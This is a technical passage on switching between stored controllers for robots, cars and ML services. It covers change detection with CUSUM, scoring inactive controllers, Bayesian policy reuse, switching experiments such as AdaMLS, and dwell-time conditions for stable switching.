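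Packing more controllers into the same range of conditions also slows selection, because the system has to run more trials and each one takes longer. The procedure identifies the right candidate by comparing the machine's response with each dynamics model's prediction. The length of each trial grows with 1/γ², where γ is the smallest difference between any two candidates' predictions, and γ shrinks as neighbouring candidates become more alike.

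The library's size matters much less when the system can read the condition directly from a sensor, because it can then skip the slow step of trying controllers on the machine. The rule check used by Pearce and colleagues also takes time proportional to the number of rules, but it is only arithmetic, and they had to copy their three rules 100,000 times or more to measure how the time grew.

### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

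Designers can also build a library without listing the conditions. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) stored many different ways of walking, hoping that some would still work after whatever damage the robot suffered.

The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The map grouped gaits by the proportion of time each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search program randomly altered stored gaits, simulated the results on an undamaged robot, and kept a new gait only if it was the fastest yet in its cell. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

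When the real robot slowed down, it tried the gait with the best predicted speed, measured the result, and corrected its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped searching when a gait's measured speed was at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any other gait. Cully and colleagues built eight maps and ran each one five times in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 experiments.

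| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found with the map (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The hand-designed gait was a weak baseline because it could not adapt. A similar search over the 36 numbers directly, without the map, is a better comparison. It found no working gait, so the search's success depended on precomputing the library.

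This success depended on mistakes having minor consequences. A walking robot that tries a bad gait loses a few seconds, but a car that tries a bad steering policy may leave the road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes one successor that does more planning, Reset-free Trial and Error. It builds a similar map, learns a dynamics model of the damaged robot, and uses the model to search ahead for good sequences of behaviours.

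### Combining stored policies without new trials

LEVER, the system that Vitenko and colleagues built, tests how far a fixed library can stretch when trials are impossible. The system receives a new task in ordinary language, splits it into subtasks, and looks up stored policies for each. If no single policy is good enough, it combines several by adding their estimates of each action's value:

Q_new(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

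Qᵢ(s, a) is policy i's estimate for action a in state s, and the weights w were all 1 in the experiments. The sum is valid only for state–action pairs that appear in the records of every policy in the combination. If only one of those policies visited a corner of the map, the combined policy has no usable estimate there. Adding a policy can therefore shrink the area in which the combined policy works.

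The tests used grid worlds of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 squares with four basic goals: reach the exit, collect gold, avoid hazards and pull a lever. When only the immediate reward of each action counted (γ = 0), combined policies performed nearly as well as policies trained from scratch for the new task, and sometimes better, and took much less time to produce. Keeping the three best candidates for each subtask gave most of the benefit. Trying every combination often took longer than training a new policy.

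Performance fell when later rewards counted too (γ = 0.99), because each Qᵢ assumes that policy i will choose all the later actions. The combined policy can't follow the gold-collecting policy and the exit-seeking policy at the same time. Later rewards matter in most control problems. For example, a driver brakes now for a bend that comes later.

The experiments with LEVER also changed only the goal. All the stored policies shared the same dynamics, so the old records remained accurate. On a newly frozen road, the recorded effects of braking would be wrong, and the LEVER results give no reason to expect that combining dry-road policies would help.

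### Adding, merging and deleting entries

A system usually adds a controller when none of the stored ones fits. In an early design by da Silva and colleagues, which Domberg and Schildbach summarize, the system creates a new dynamics model and policy when no stored dynamics model predicts accurately enough. Test failures can also justify an addition. Pearce and colleagues concluded from the few crashes in their busiest setting that this setting needed more controllers with their own rules. A new controller should pass admission tests before the system can select it.

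Merging makes sense when neighbouring controllers already cover an entry's conditions. Anderson and colleagues call a set redundant if it contains a member that covers nothing that the others don't. If tests showed that each controller in the gain example tolerated an error of 20% instead of 9%, every second one could be removed, leaving 11 to cover the range. The merged library would be quicker to search. Merging goes too far when one policy has to learn conflicting tasks, as with the speeds of 10 and 100.

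Deleting a controller is riskier, because one that has been idle for months may be needed again in winter. McKinnon and Schoellig (2018), in *Experience Recommendation for Long Term Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, describe an earlier controller that stored a fixed amount of driving data and overwrote the oldest. Whenever conditions changed, it gradually lost what it had learned about the old ones. During the transition it mixed data from both, which made its estimates of its own error unreliable. For their 900 kg robot, which drove the same path repeatedly, they kept the data from every run. The robot uses data from the past run that best matches its recent driving, and rejects runs whose predictions are too far off. If no run fits, it returns step by step to a cautious starting model of its dynamics. The control calculation uses only 50 data points at a time, so a long history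 doesn't slow it down.

Storage is cheap, so a sensible compromise is to remove a doubtful controller from the list of candidates but keep its file and test results. Deleting a controller is reasonable when a newer one does better in every condition the old one covered, including the rare ones.

### Why stored controllers fail together

A library of many controllers offers much less protection than it seems to if they all share a weakness. Suppose that each of three controllers fails in 10% of new conditions. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of new conditions. But if 5% of new conditions expose a flaw common to all three, they all fail in at least 5%, or at least 50 times as often.

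Such flaws can come from shared training data, simulators or components. If a simulator overstates tyre grip, every controller trained in it will brake too late. In Pearce and colleagues' car, the normal and cautious modes use the same steering network, so an input that makes the network fail disables both. The car also uses a single distance sensor to determine which of its three modes may run, so a faulty reading could keep it in normal mode with a pedestrian ahead.

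When the robot lost a leg, whole regions of promising gaits in the map stopped working at once, because they all relied on that leg. The map still held good gaits because Cully and colleagues had forced it to include, for each leg, some that barely used it. If they had instead kept the 13,000 fastest gaits overall, many would probably have been near-copies that needed all six legs. Sorting gaits in other ways, even by six properties picked at random from 63, gave similar results in simulation, so variety seems to matter more than how the gaits are sorted.

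Designers can vary the training data, simulator and sensors used for each learned controller. They can also run every controller through the same set of difficult tests and look for conditions in which all of them fail. The library needs a new controller for those conditions, or the system will have to rely on its fallback when they occur.

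## Detecting a change and choosing a replacement

A system with a library of controllers must detect when the active one no longer suits the conditions, then choose a stored one that would do better. Choosing is usually harder. For example, prediction errors can show within about a second that a road has lost grip, but they don't show how the other controllers would have driven on it.

### A cumulative-sum test

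The simplest alarm goes off when a single prediction error exceeds a limit. It misses any change that makes every error slightly worse. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches such changes by adding up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the latest prediction error, and k is the error the designers tolerate at each step. In normal conditions, subtracting k keeps bringing the total Sₜ back to zero. After a change, the errors exceed k on average, so the total climbs, and the system raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h.

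Suppose a car's dynamics model predicts how far the car will travel in each twentieth of a second of braking. On dry asphalt the error (actual distance minus predicted distance) averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. On ice the error averages 1 cm. A common choice for k is halfway between the two averages, or 0.5 cm. In this invented run, the road turns icy after step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
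|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (cm) | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Total S | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

With h = 0.5, the test raises a false alarm at step 4. It detects the ice at step 9 with h = 2 and at step 13 with h = 4. No threshold on individual errors would have separated the two surfaces, because the error at step 4, on dry asphalt, is larger than three of the errors on ice.

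A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. For independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives these averages for the braking car:

| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm | Delay if errors rise by 1 cm | Delay if errors rise by 0.25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 47 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 37 seconds |
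| 12 | 14.5 hours | 1.2 seconds | 4.8 minutes |

For a large change, each extra unit of h adds only about a tenth of a second to the delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. But a rise of 0.25 cm is smaller than k, so the total has no upward trend and crosses the threshold only through a chance run of large errors. The table also underestimates how often false alarms occur, because real prediction errors are rarely independent. A long downhill stretch, for example, makes all of them larger, which pushes the total up quickly.

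The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only compares its stored controllers again, a false alarm does little harm. If the alarm starts an hour of retraining, as it can in REPTILE, the designers should accept a longer detection delay to get fewer false alarms.

### Probing for changes that normal operation hides

A monitor collects data only from situations the active controller encounters. A good controller avoids poor actions, so the system learns little about them and may not detect when one becomes useful, as with the shortcuts some of Balloch's agents never found.

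*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds scheduled tests to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the method inserts a probing episode in which it picks every action at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to look for changes, never to train the policy.

For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, the method records the reward and the next state, writing a 1 for the state that follows and a 0 for every other. A change in the rewards or the dynamics shifts the average of at least one of these streams of numbers. When a statistical test detects such a shift, the method restarts the learning algorithm and clears the data collected for the test.

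Gerogiannis and colleagues measure a change-detection test by its false-alarm probability and its latency. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the test raises any alarm during a whole run without changes. The latency is the number of episodes it needs after a change to raise an alarm with a chosen high probability. The theory requires changes to be far enough apart for the test to collect enough samples between them, which can take a long time. Suppose there are four actions, a random policy reaches the rarest state in 5% of episodes, and one episode in fifty is a probe. Each probe then samples a given action in that state with probability 0.05/4, or 1.25%, so collecting ten samples takes about 800 probes, or 40,000 episodes.

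The method did well even when changes came faster than its theory allows. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it in ten small simulated environments for 50,000 episodes each, with an average of up to 659 abrupt changes per run, and it earned more total reward than every rival. One rival, MASTER, raises an alarm when rewards are worse than its theory permits in an unchanging environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest settings this alarm could not go off before about 10¹⁹ episodes, so the proof that the test eventually works is of little practical use.

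DARLING has no library of trained controllers and relearns from scratch after each alarm, though its tests could equally trigger a switch to a stored controller. Its random actions are a bigger obstacle to using it on a real machine, because actions that are harmless in a grid world are unacceptable in a car at speed.

In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call a change dormant if the data have the same probability distribution with or without it while the current policy stays in charge. Passive monitoring cannot detect such a change, however long it continues. For example, a robot may have a weak motor in a joint that its present task never uses. Adjusting the threshold of a CUSUM test does not help, because the change does not affect the errors. A car cruising along a straight road at constant speed comes close to this case. It needs so little grip that its data look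 much the same on damp asphalt and on ice until the driver brakes.

The system locates faults with short diagnostic movements, each of which exercises one mechanism. For each movement, a dynamics model predicts how a healthy machine and a machine with a known fault would respond. The system measures how far the real response departs from the healthy prediction in the direction of the faulty one, then updates its probabilities for where the fault lies. It next picks the movement with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost.

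Hidden faults remain hard to find. On a simulated four-legged robot, choosing diagnostic movements at random detected 8.5% of the faults, the best alternative method detected 32.5%, and Nguyen and Huynh's method detected 55.5%. On a simulated humanoid, their method detected 16.5% and the best alternative 24%. Averaged over several machines, their method's detection rate rose from about 20% with two diagnostic movements to 48% with four.

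Before a new task begins, the system calculates a lower bound on the repaired policy's return that should hold with high probability. If the bound is too low, the system uses a fallback. The bound's reliability depends on the calibration data. When faults had a severity not included in that data, the violation rate was 27%, even though the system chose the fallback 64% of the time.

### Why an inactive controller has no score

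Once the system has detected a change, it should ideally choose a replacement based on how much reward each stored controller would earn in the new conditions. The current data can't show this directly, because a controller's actions affect which states come next. For example, if the active controller slows to 30 km/h before a bend that a stored controller would have entered at 50 km/h, the data show how the car behaves at 30 km/h but not how it would handle the bend at 50 km/h.

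Learned components that only make predictions do not have this problem. A forecast of electricity demand doesn't change the demand, so a system can run several forecasters on the same data and compare their errors afterwards. *Self-Adaptive Service Selection for Machine Learning Continuous Delivery* (Hadadian Nejad Yousefi, Degeler and Lazovik, 2024) describes a system that does this in "what-if" runs alongside the active forecaster. On 16 years of hourly energy data, its error was up to 34% lower than that of the best single forecaster. Perfect choices at every point would have made the error 38% lower. Switching between controllers probably won't get this close to perfect, because the alternatives are much harder to compare.

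There are three ways to score inactive controllers: simulate them, estimate their rewards statistically from recorded actions, or let them run.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) gives a precise version of simulation. It assumes that the designers know the dynamics and that only the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, are unknown. After each step, the system works out the disturbance and replays it for every inactive controller.

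For example, suppose the state follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where u is the action and w the disturbance, and the goal is to bring x to zero. The active controller uses u = −0.5x, and a stored one would use u = −0.2x. Both start from x = 10.

- In the first step, the active controller applies u = −5. Without a disturbance the next state would be 4, but the system measures 5, so w = 1. The stored controller would have applied −2 and reached 9 − 2 + 1 = 8.
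- In the second step, the active controller applies −2.5 at x = 5. The expected state is 2 and the measured one is 1.5, so w = −0.5. The stored controller would have been at 8, applied −1.6, and reached 7.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = 5.1.

If the penalty after each step is x², the active controller's total so far is 27.25, and the stored controller's would have been 90.01. The system could calculate both totals without running the stored controller.

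Nakamura and colleagues use these costs in a switching rule that selects each controller with probability proportional to exp(−η × its total cost so far), where η sets how strongly the rule favours low-cost controllers. They measure the rule by its regret, the difference between its total cost and that of the best single controller in hindsight. With T steps and N controllers, the regret grows as √(T log N). Earlier methods that had access only to the active controller's cost had regret that grew as T^(2/3)N^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 steps and 21 controllers, these expressions come to about 174 and 1,280. Their constant factors differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much knowing every controller's cost helps.

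The replay is unreliable when the assumed dynamics no longer hold, which is the most important case here. On a newly frozen road, the system would record the missing grip as a disturbance, but the size of that disturbance depends on how hard the car brakes. A value recovered during gentle braking would make a hard-braking controller look much better than it is. Nakamura and colleagues allow disturbances whose effect depends on the action, provided that the designers know how the effect varies with the action. Their guarantee also assumes that disturbances do not react to the system's choices, so it does not cover an opponent who manipulates the measured signals to provoke or suppress a switch.

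Off-policy estimation needs no dynamics model. It takes recorded runs of the active controller and gives more weight to those that the candidate would have been likely to produce. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

(probability that the candidate picks the recorded action) / (probability that the active controller picks it)

Suppose the active controller brakes hard with probability 0.2 and gently with 0.8, and a candidate brakes hard with probability 0.9 and gently with 0.1. A step with hard braking multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a step with gentle braking multiplies it by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Ten steps with hard braking in a row give a weight of about 3.4 million, so one rare run can dominate the estimate. The calculation fails altogether if the active controller always takes the same action in a given state, as many deployed controllers do, because the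 data then never include any other action in that state. Also, only data collected since the change are relevant, and there are hardly any just after it.

The remaining option is to let a candidate run. The score then reflects actual performance, but a bad candidate affects the real system, and the system learns about only one controller at a time. A trial-based rule also needs a way to decide which candidate to try next. Sun and Jadbabaie pick the one with the highest average score plus a bonus of √(a/q), where q is the number of times the system has tried it and a sets the size of the bonus. With a = 0.25, a controller that averages 0.6 over ten trials gets 0.76, while one that averages 0.5 over two trials gets 0.85 and runs next. The system therefore gives a controller with few trials another chance before rejecting it.

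### Scoring every candidate from the same data

Estimator-based supervision gets around the missing rewards by scoring the dynamics models stored with the controllers instead of the controllers themselves.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, divide the supervisor into three parts. The first, a multi-estimator, runs all the dynamics models side by side. The second turns each model's prediction errors into a running score. The third, the switching logic, selects the controller whose dynamics model has the lowest score and uses a dwell time or hysteresis to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

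The method can score all candidates at once because every dynamics model predicts the result of the action that the active controller has just taken. The scores don't depend on what the other controllers would have done. With the 21 gains in Anderson and colleagues' library, each new measurement gives 21 prediction errors, even though only one controller is running.

Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997), in *Adaptive control using multiple models*, combined this kind of switching with tuning. The score associated with their approach is

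Jᵢ(t) = αeᵢ(t)² + β ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λ(t − s)) eᵢ(s)² ds

Here eᵢ is the prediction error of dynamics model i. The first term depends on the latest error, and the integral adds up past errors, with the weight on older ones falling at a rate set by λ. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms.

The choice of λ strongly affects how soon the system switches. Suppose that a dry-road dynamics model has an error of 0.2 on dry asphalt and 1 on ice, and that an ice model has the reverse. The car has driven on dry asphalt for a long time when it meets ice. With α = 0, β = 1 and λ = 0.5 per second, the ice model's score drops below the dry-road model's after ln 2/λ, or about 1.4 seconds. With λ = 0.05, this takes 14 seconds. Setting α to 1 while λ is 0.5 shortens the delay to 0.6 seconds but makes the score more sensitive to a single bad measurement. With α = 0 and no fading (λ = 0), a car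 that had spent 1,000 seconds on dry asphalt would need another 1,000 seconds on ice before it switched. Fading is therefore needed when conditions can change, as on a road that freezes. An integral without fading, which Hespanha and colleagues use in one of their examples, suits a machine whose properties are unknown but fixed.

In one simulation, Hespanha and colleagues used 42 dynamics models to control a system with two unknown quantities that changed over time and never exactly matched any of the models. They tested two sets of controllers with the same switching logic. The second set performed as well as the first, with control signals about a tenth the size in some conditions. This separation between controllers and switching logic is attractive for trained controllers because designers can replace one without redesigning the supervisor.

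A small prediction error does not prove that the system has identified the right conditions. On a straight road at constant speed, the dry-road and ice models may predict equally well, so the system may choose the wrong controller. Under Hespanha and colleagues' theory, such mistakes are tolerable if each controller meets a condition called detectability: while controller i is active, the machine's state stays bounded as long as eᵢ stays small. A wrong controller then either keeps the state bounded, which limits the harm, or produces large errors that lead to a switch. For linear systems, standard design methods can guarantee detectability. For neural-network controllers, engineers usually have to rely on testing, which provides much weaker evidence.

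The theory also requires at least one dynamics model to predict well. If none does, the lowest score belongs to the least bad candidate, much like the highest reward in REPTILE's ranking. Setting an upper limit on the winning score would reveal this problem. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes another remedy. The supervisor first selects the best fixed dynamics model, then tunes an adjustable one on new data and switches to it once it predicts better. The system then computes a new controller from the tuned model. This is quick for the linear designs in much of this literature, but a neural network would need retraining.

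Switching has a long record, but its speed is less certain. Sun and Jadbabaie point out that the classical theory guarantees that the system eventually becomes stable but does not quantify how long it takes to find a suitable controller. Switching also may not be the best way to use several dynamics models. In *Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Using Multiple Models*, Narendra and Han report that their newer, different method performed far better than switching in extensive simulations of linear systems.

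### Recognizing an old condition or creating a new one

Bayesian policy reuse considers how uncertain the best explanation is and how serious a mistake would be, both of which are ignored when a system simply selects that explanation. The library stores how each controller performs in each known condition. The system keeps a probability for every condition, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each observation, and compares the controllers by their expected performance.

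A car might have controllers for dry, wet and icy roads. It initially assigns probabilities of 90% to a dry road, 8% to a wet one and 2% to ice, and uses the dry-road controller. The controller then performs unusually poorly for a minute. If the probability of such a minute is 5% on a dry road, 50% on a wet one and 95% on ice, multiplying each initial probability by the matching figure gives 0.045, 0.040 and 0.019. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of 43% for dry, 38% for wet and 18% for ice.

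| Controller | Reward on dry road | Reward on wet road | Reward on ice | Expected reward before | Expected reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100 | 40 | −200 | 89 | 22 |
| Wet | 80 | 70 | −100 | 76 | 43 |
| Ice | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 48 |

The system switches to the ice controller, although ice is still the least likely condition, because a mistake on ice is serious enough to justify caution at a probability of 18%. A rule that always followed the most likely condition would have kept the dry-road controller. In many versions, the system also scores a controller somewhat higher if trying it would help tell the conditions apart.

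The basic method has no way to conclude that the condition is new. If the road is covered in gravel, the probabilities still add up to 100% over dry, wet and icy. Change-point methods such as MBCD handle this by adding an option for an unknown condition. One way is to run a separate CUSUM total for each stored dynamics model:

Wᵢ ← max(0, Wᵢ + log(pᵢ/p))

Here pᵢ is the probability that stored dynamics model i assigned to the latest measurement, and p is the probability that the current model assigned to it. Each stored model's total rises while that model fits the data better than the current one. Another total represents a condition not in the library, and it rises when the measurements are far from the current model's predictions. If a stored model's total crosses the threshold first, the system returns to a known controller. If the total for the unknown condition crosses first, the system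 creates a new library entry and starts training for that condition.

The threshold now controls the size of the library as well as the number of false alarms. If it is too low, a few minutes of noisy data can cause the system to add a duplicate of an existing condition, and each duplicate slows later searches. If it is too high, the system assigns unfamiliar conditions to the nearest existing category and may pick a controller that is unsuited to them.

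### Choosing an image detector under load

Most work on switching in software engineering concerns speed and cost, where the choice is much easier. *Towards Self-Adaptive Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Through QoS-Aware Model Switching* (Kulkarni, Marda and Vaidhyanathan, 2023) presents AdaMLS, which switches between five versions of YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in images. The smallest version takes 45 milliseconds per image and scores 28 on a standard accuracy measure, while the largest takes 766 milliseconds and scores 50.7.

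AdaMLS prepares its rules in advance:

1. It runs all five detectors on the same set of test images and records each one's processing time, processor use and confidence, a number that the detector attaches to its own results.
2. For each detector, it groups the images by processing time with k-means clustering.
3. For each group, it calculates 90% confidence intervals for the results of that detector and of the other four on the same images. The table of intervals predicts how a switch would change the speed and the confidence.

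While the service runs, it repeats a MAPE-K loop:

1. It averages the last 50 results and finds the group that they most resemble.
2. From that group's processing times, it calculates the range of request rates that the active detector can handle. An interval of 50 to 100 milliseconds per image, for instance, would mean 10 to 20 images a second.
3. It compares this range with the current request rate, which it adjusts for images already waiting. If the rate lies outside, it waits a quarter of a second to avoid needless switches and then starts to plan.
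4. It lists the detectors that are fast enough and picks the one whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. If none is fast enough, it keeps the active one.

Step 4 is cautious because it ranks the detectors by a pessimistic estimate of confidence instead of the average. This ranking is possible only because a detector's output doesn't affect the next image, so one set of test images works for all five.

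Kulkarni and colleagues sent 25,000 images to the service at up to 28 requests a second, in a pattern based on web traffic during the 1998 football World Cup. They compared AdaMLS with the smallest detector alone and with a rule that switches detectors at fixed request rates.

| | Smallest detector only | Fixed thresholds | AdaMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | None | 49 | 308 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
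| Responses outside the time limits | 365 | 7,731 | 927 |
| Average confidence | 0.535 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| Images below the confidence limit | 9,770 | 5,843 | 6,137 |

AdaMLS's response time was a quarter of the fixed rule's, with almost no drop in confidence. AdaMLS switched six times as often, but this did no harm because the service keeps all five detectors in memory and a switch takes less than a hundredth of a second. The fixed rule may have done worse only because its thresholds were badly chosen, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not test it with better ones.

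They also report that AdaMLS beat the smallest detector by 39% on a combined measure of utility, but the formula for this measure rewards some slower responses. For response times between 0.1 and 1 second, it adds the time to the utility, so a reply after 0.9 seconds scores higher than one after 0.2. The confidence figures don't show whether the detections were correct, and the experiment could not check this because the test images had no labels. AdaMLS would rate a confident detector highly even if its detections were wrong.

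Kulkarni and colleagues designed AdaMLS to optimize quality of service, and it does not check physical safety. If a car's detector missed a pedestrian because the system was busy, average confidence would barely change.

The same group later packaged the image service as *SWITCH* (Marda, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan, 2024), a test bed for such rules where other researchers can upload their own images, traffic patterns and switching code. In the group's own test, with 10,000 images and a newer set of YOLOv5 detectors, AdaMLS found 47,026 objects, 24% more than the smallest detector alone, and raised average confidence from 0.65 to 0.70. A switch took about 100 microseconds.

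AdaMLS used slower detectors, at 33 milliseconds per image against 15, yet the total time per image, including the wait in the queue, fell from 0.35 to 0.25 seconds. Slower processing should lengthen a queue, so something other than the detectors probably affected the timing. The test also lacks a comparison with fixed thresholds, which SWITCH offers, so it adds little evidence that the more elaborate rule is necessary.

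### Choosing a driver for each traffic scenario

In *Data-driven Adaptive ML-enabled Edge-cloud System Framework*, Cho and Ko applied this kind of switching to simulated driving, where a poor choice can cause a crash. They presented an early version in 2025 and published the full study in the *Journal of Web Engineering* in April 2026.

The first attempt used a hand-written rule. A large neural network drove the car within 50 metres of a junction, and a simple rule-based driver took over elsewhere to save computing power. The combination often scored lower than the neural network alone, because pedestrians and obstacles also appear away from junctions and the simple driver handled them badly.

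For the main study, they learned the switching rule in advance, from scores obtained in simulation. They generated 100,000 random traffic scenarios and ran two drivers on 10,000 of them, which took about 23 hours. One driver was a small neural network, and the other was a rule-based driver that tries to keep its distance from other cars. They labelled each of the 10,000 scenarios with the driver that scored higher, or with the neural network if the two tied. They then trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from over 400 features, such as the curves of the road and the positions of up to 36 other vehicles.

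On the other 90,000 scenarios, the neural network alone had an average driving score of 0.7685 and the rule-based driver 0.7080. Switching between them raised the average to 0.7884, 2.6% higher than the neural network alone. The ten trees that Cho and Ko trained all gave nearly the same result, so the gain is probably not due to chance in training.

However, the tree was not very good at choosing between the two drivers. The rule-based driver was the better choice in 21,520 scenarios, but the tree selected it in only 32.8% of them. It also selected the rule-based driver in about 6,300 scenarios where it should not have, so nearly half of its switches away from the neural network were mistakes. The average score still rose because the good switches gained more than the bad ones lost. This is a safety concern because the average can improve even when the system causes some crashes that the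 neural network would have avoided. Cho and Ko do not say how often that happened.

They overstate how much computing the switching saves. They report that it doubled the speed, from 479 to 970 simulation steps a second, and conclude that it halved the computing load. But 970 is the average of the two drivers' speeds, weighted by the number of scenarios each one drove. The rule-based driver runs at 3,780 steps a second but drove in only about 15% of the scenarios. The neural network drove in the other 85%, so if the scenarios are about equally long, the total computing time fell by roughly 13%.

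The tree's input describes the start of each scenario, including vehicles that a real car might not be able to detect. The experiment therefore seems closer to choosing a controller before a drive than to switching controllers during one. It does not test a new controller taking over at speed, halfway through a bend.

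## When changing controllers is safe

Even a controller that suits the new conditions can cause an accident if the system switches to it at the wrong moment or switches away too soon. Stability and safety both matter here. A system is stable if its state settles at a target, and stays near the target whenever it starts near it. It is safe if its state never enters a forbidden region, such as the oncoming lane.

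Neither safety nor stability implies the other. A car that weaves gently within its lane for a whole journey is safe, but it is not stable because it never settles. If it swerves over the centre line before settling, it is stable but the swerve is unsafe. Most proofs about switching cover only one of the two properties, so designers have to check which one.

### Two good controllers that combine badly

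Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe how far a machine is from its target, which is (0, 0). At each step, controller 1 turns the state (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0), and controller 2 turns it into (0, 2x₁). As matrices, these are

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Either controller alone brings any state to zero within two steps. From (3, 5), for instance, controller 1 gives (10, 0) and then (0, 0). But if the machine starts at (1, 0) and the controllers take turns, beginning with controller 2, the state runs

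(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0)

and grows fourfold every two steps. Controller 2 replaces x₂ with twice x₁. It would erase that number at its next step, but the system switches first, and controller 1 doubles it again.

A sensible switching rule can produce this growing sequence if its measurements arrive one step late. The better choice is controller 1 at (1, 0), where it reaches zero at once, and controller 2 at (0, 2). A rule that always picks the better controller for the current state works perfectly without the delay, but with it the rule picks the controller that suited the previous state, which is the wrong one every time.

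### How long to wait between switches

In this example, keeping each controller for two steps is enough to prevent the problem. The general remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. (The waiting window has a different purpose, which is to test how well the new controller performs.) Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed this in 1999 to a limit on the average. They allow at most

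N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

switches in any period of length T. Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀ allows for an occasional burst of quick switches.

The argument uses a Lyapunov function V for each controller, an energy measure that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. V keeps falling while its controller is active, as friction drains energy from a pendulum.

1. While one controller is active, its V falls at a rate of at least λ, so after t seconds it is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
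2. At a switch the state stays where it is, but the system now needs the new controller's V, which may be up to μ times larger.
3. After N switches in T seconds, V(T) ≤ μ^N e^(−λT) V(0).
4. Putting in the limit on N gives V(T) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ)T) V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if λ is larger than ln μ/τ, which means

τ > ln μ / λ

If μ is 4 and λ is 0.5 per second, the average interval between switches must exceed (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. Hespanha and Morse proved that, for a family of stable linear controllers, some average interval is always long enough for stability, whatever the size of the bursts. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives the threshold as a formula of this kind.

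The two-matrix example follows the same pattern, with time measured in steps instead of seconds. Take V₁ = x₁² + 16x₂² for controller 1 and V₂ = 16x₁² + x₂² for controller 2. Each falls by at least a factor of four per step while its controller is active, and a switch can multiply the energy by up to 16. In the growing sequence, V starts at 16, falls to 4, jumps to 64 at the switch, falls to 16, and jumps to 256. The condition requires an average of more than ln 16/ln 4 = 2 steps between switches. With a weight of 100 instead of 16, the threshold drops to 1.4 steps. An interval that meets the condition is long enough, but a better energy measure may show that a shorter one is too.

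A system that is stable in this sense can still move far from its target at first. Suppose the system with μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 switches every 4 seconds on average, with bursts of up to three extra switches (N₀ = 3). The bound allows V to rise 64-fold at first and takes about 27 seconds to fall back to V's starting value. If V measures squared distance, the machine could temporarily be eight times as far from its target as when it started, which could be unsafe on a narrow road.

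If a single energy measure falls under every controller, then μ is 1, ln μ is 0, and the system is stable no matter how fast it switches. This would be a good property to aim for when training a library of controllers, though finding such a measure for several neural networks is hard.

### Fixed intervals, averages and hysteresis

Requiring each controller to stay active for a minimum time protects better than requiring the same time only on average. Della Rossa and Tanwani show this with two controllers that each make the state spiral slowly in toward the target. The system is stable if each controller runs for at least 2.1 time units before every switch. If the first instead runs for 1.11 units and the second for 4.71, in a repeating cycle, the average is 2.91, well above 2.1, but the state moves almost 10% further from the target in each cycle.

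This happens because the first controller moves the state roughly along an ellipse, and a quarter turn from the narrow side to the long side multiplies its distance from the target by 1.41. The second controller then moves it along a near-circle to where the first can push it outward again. The slow inward drift removes only 22% of the distance per cycle, too little to offset this growth. Della Rossa and Tanwani calculate that an average of 5.47 is sufficient, so the true threshold lies between 2.91 and 5.47.

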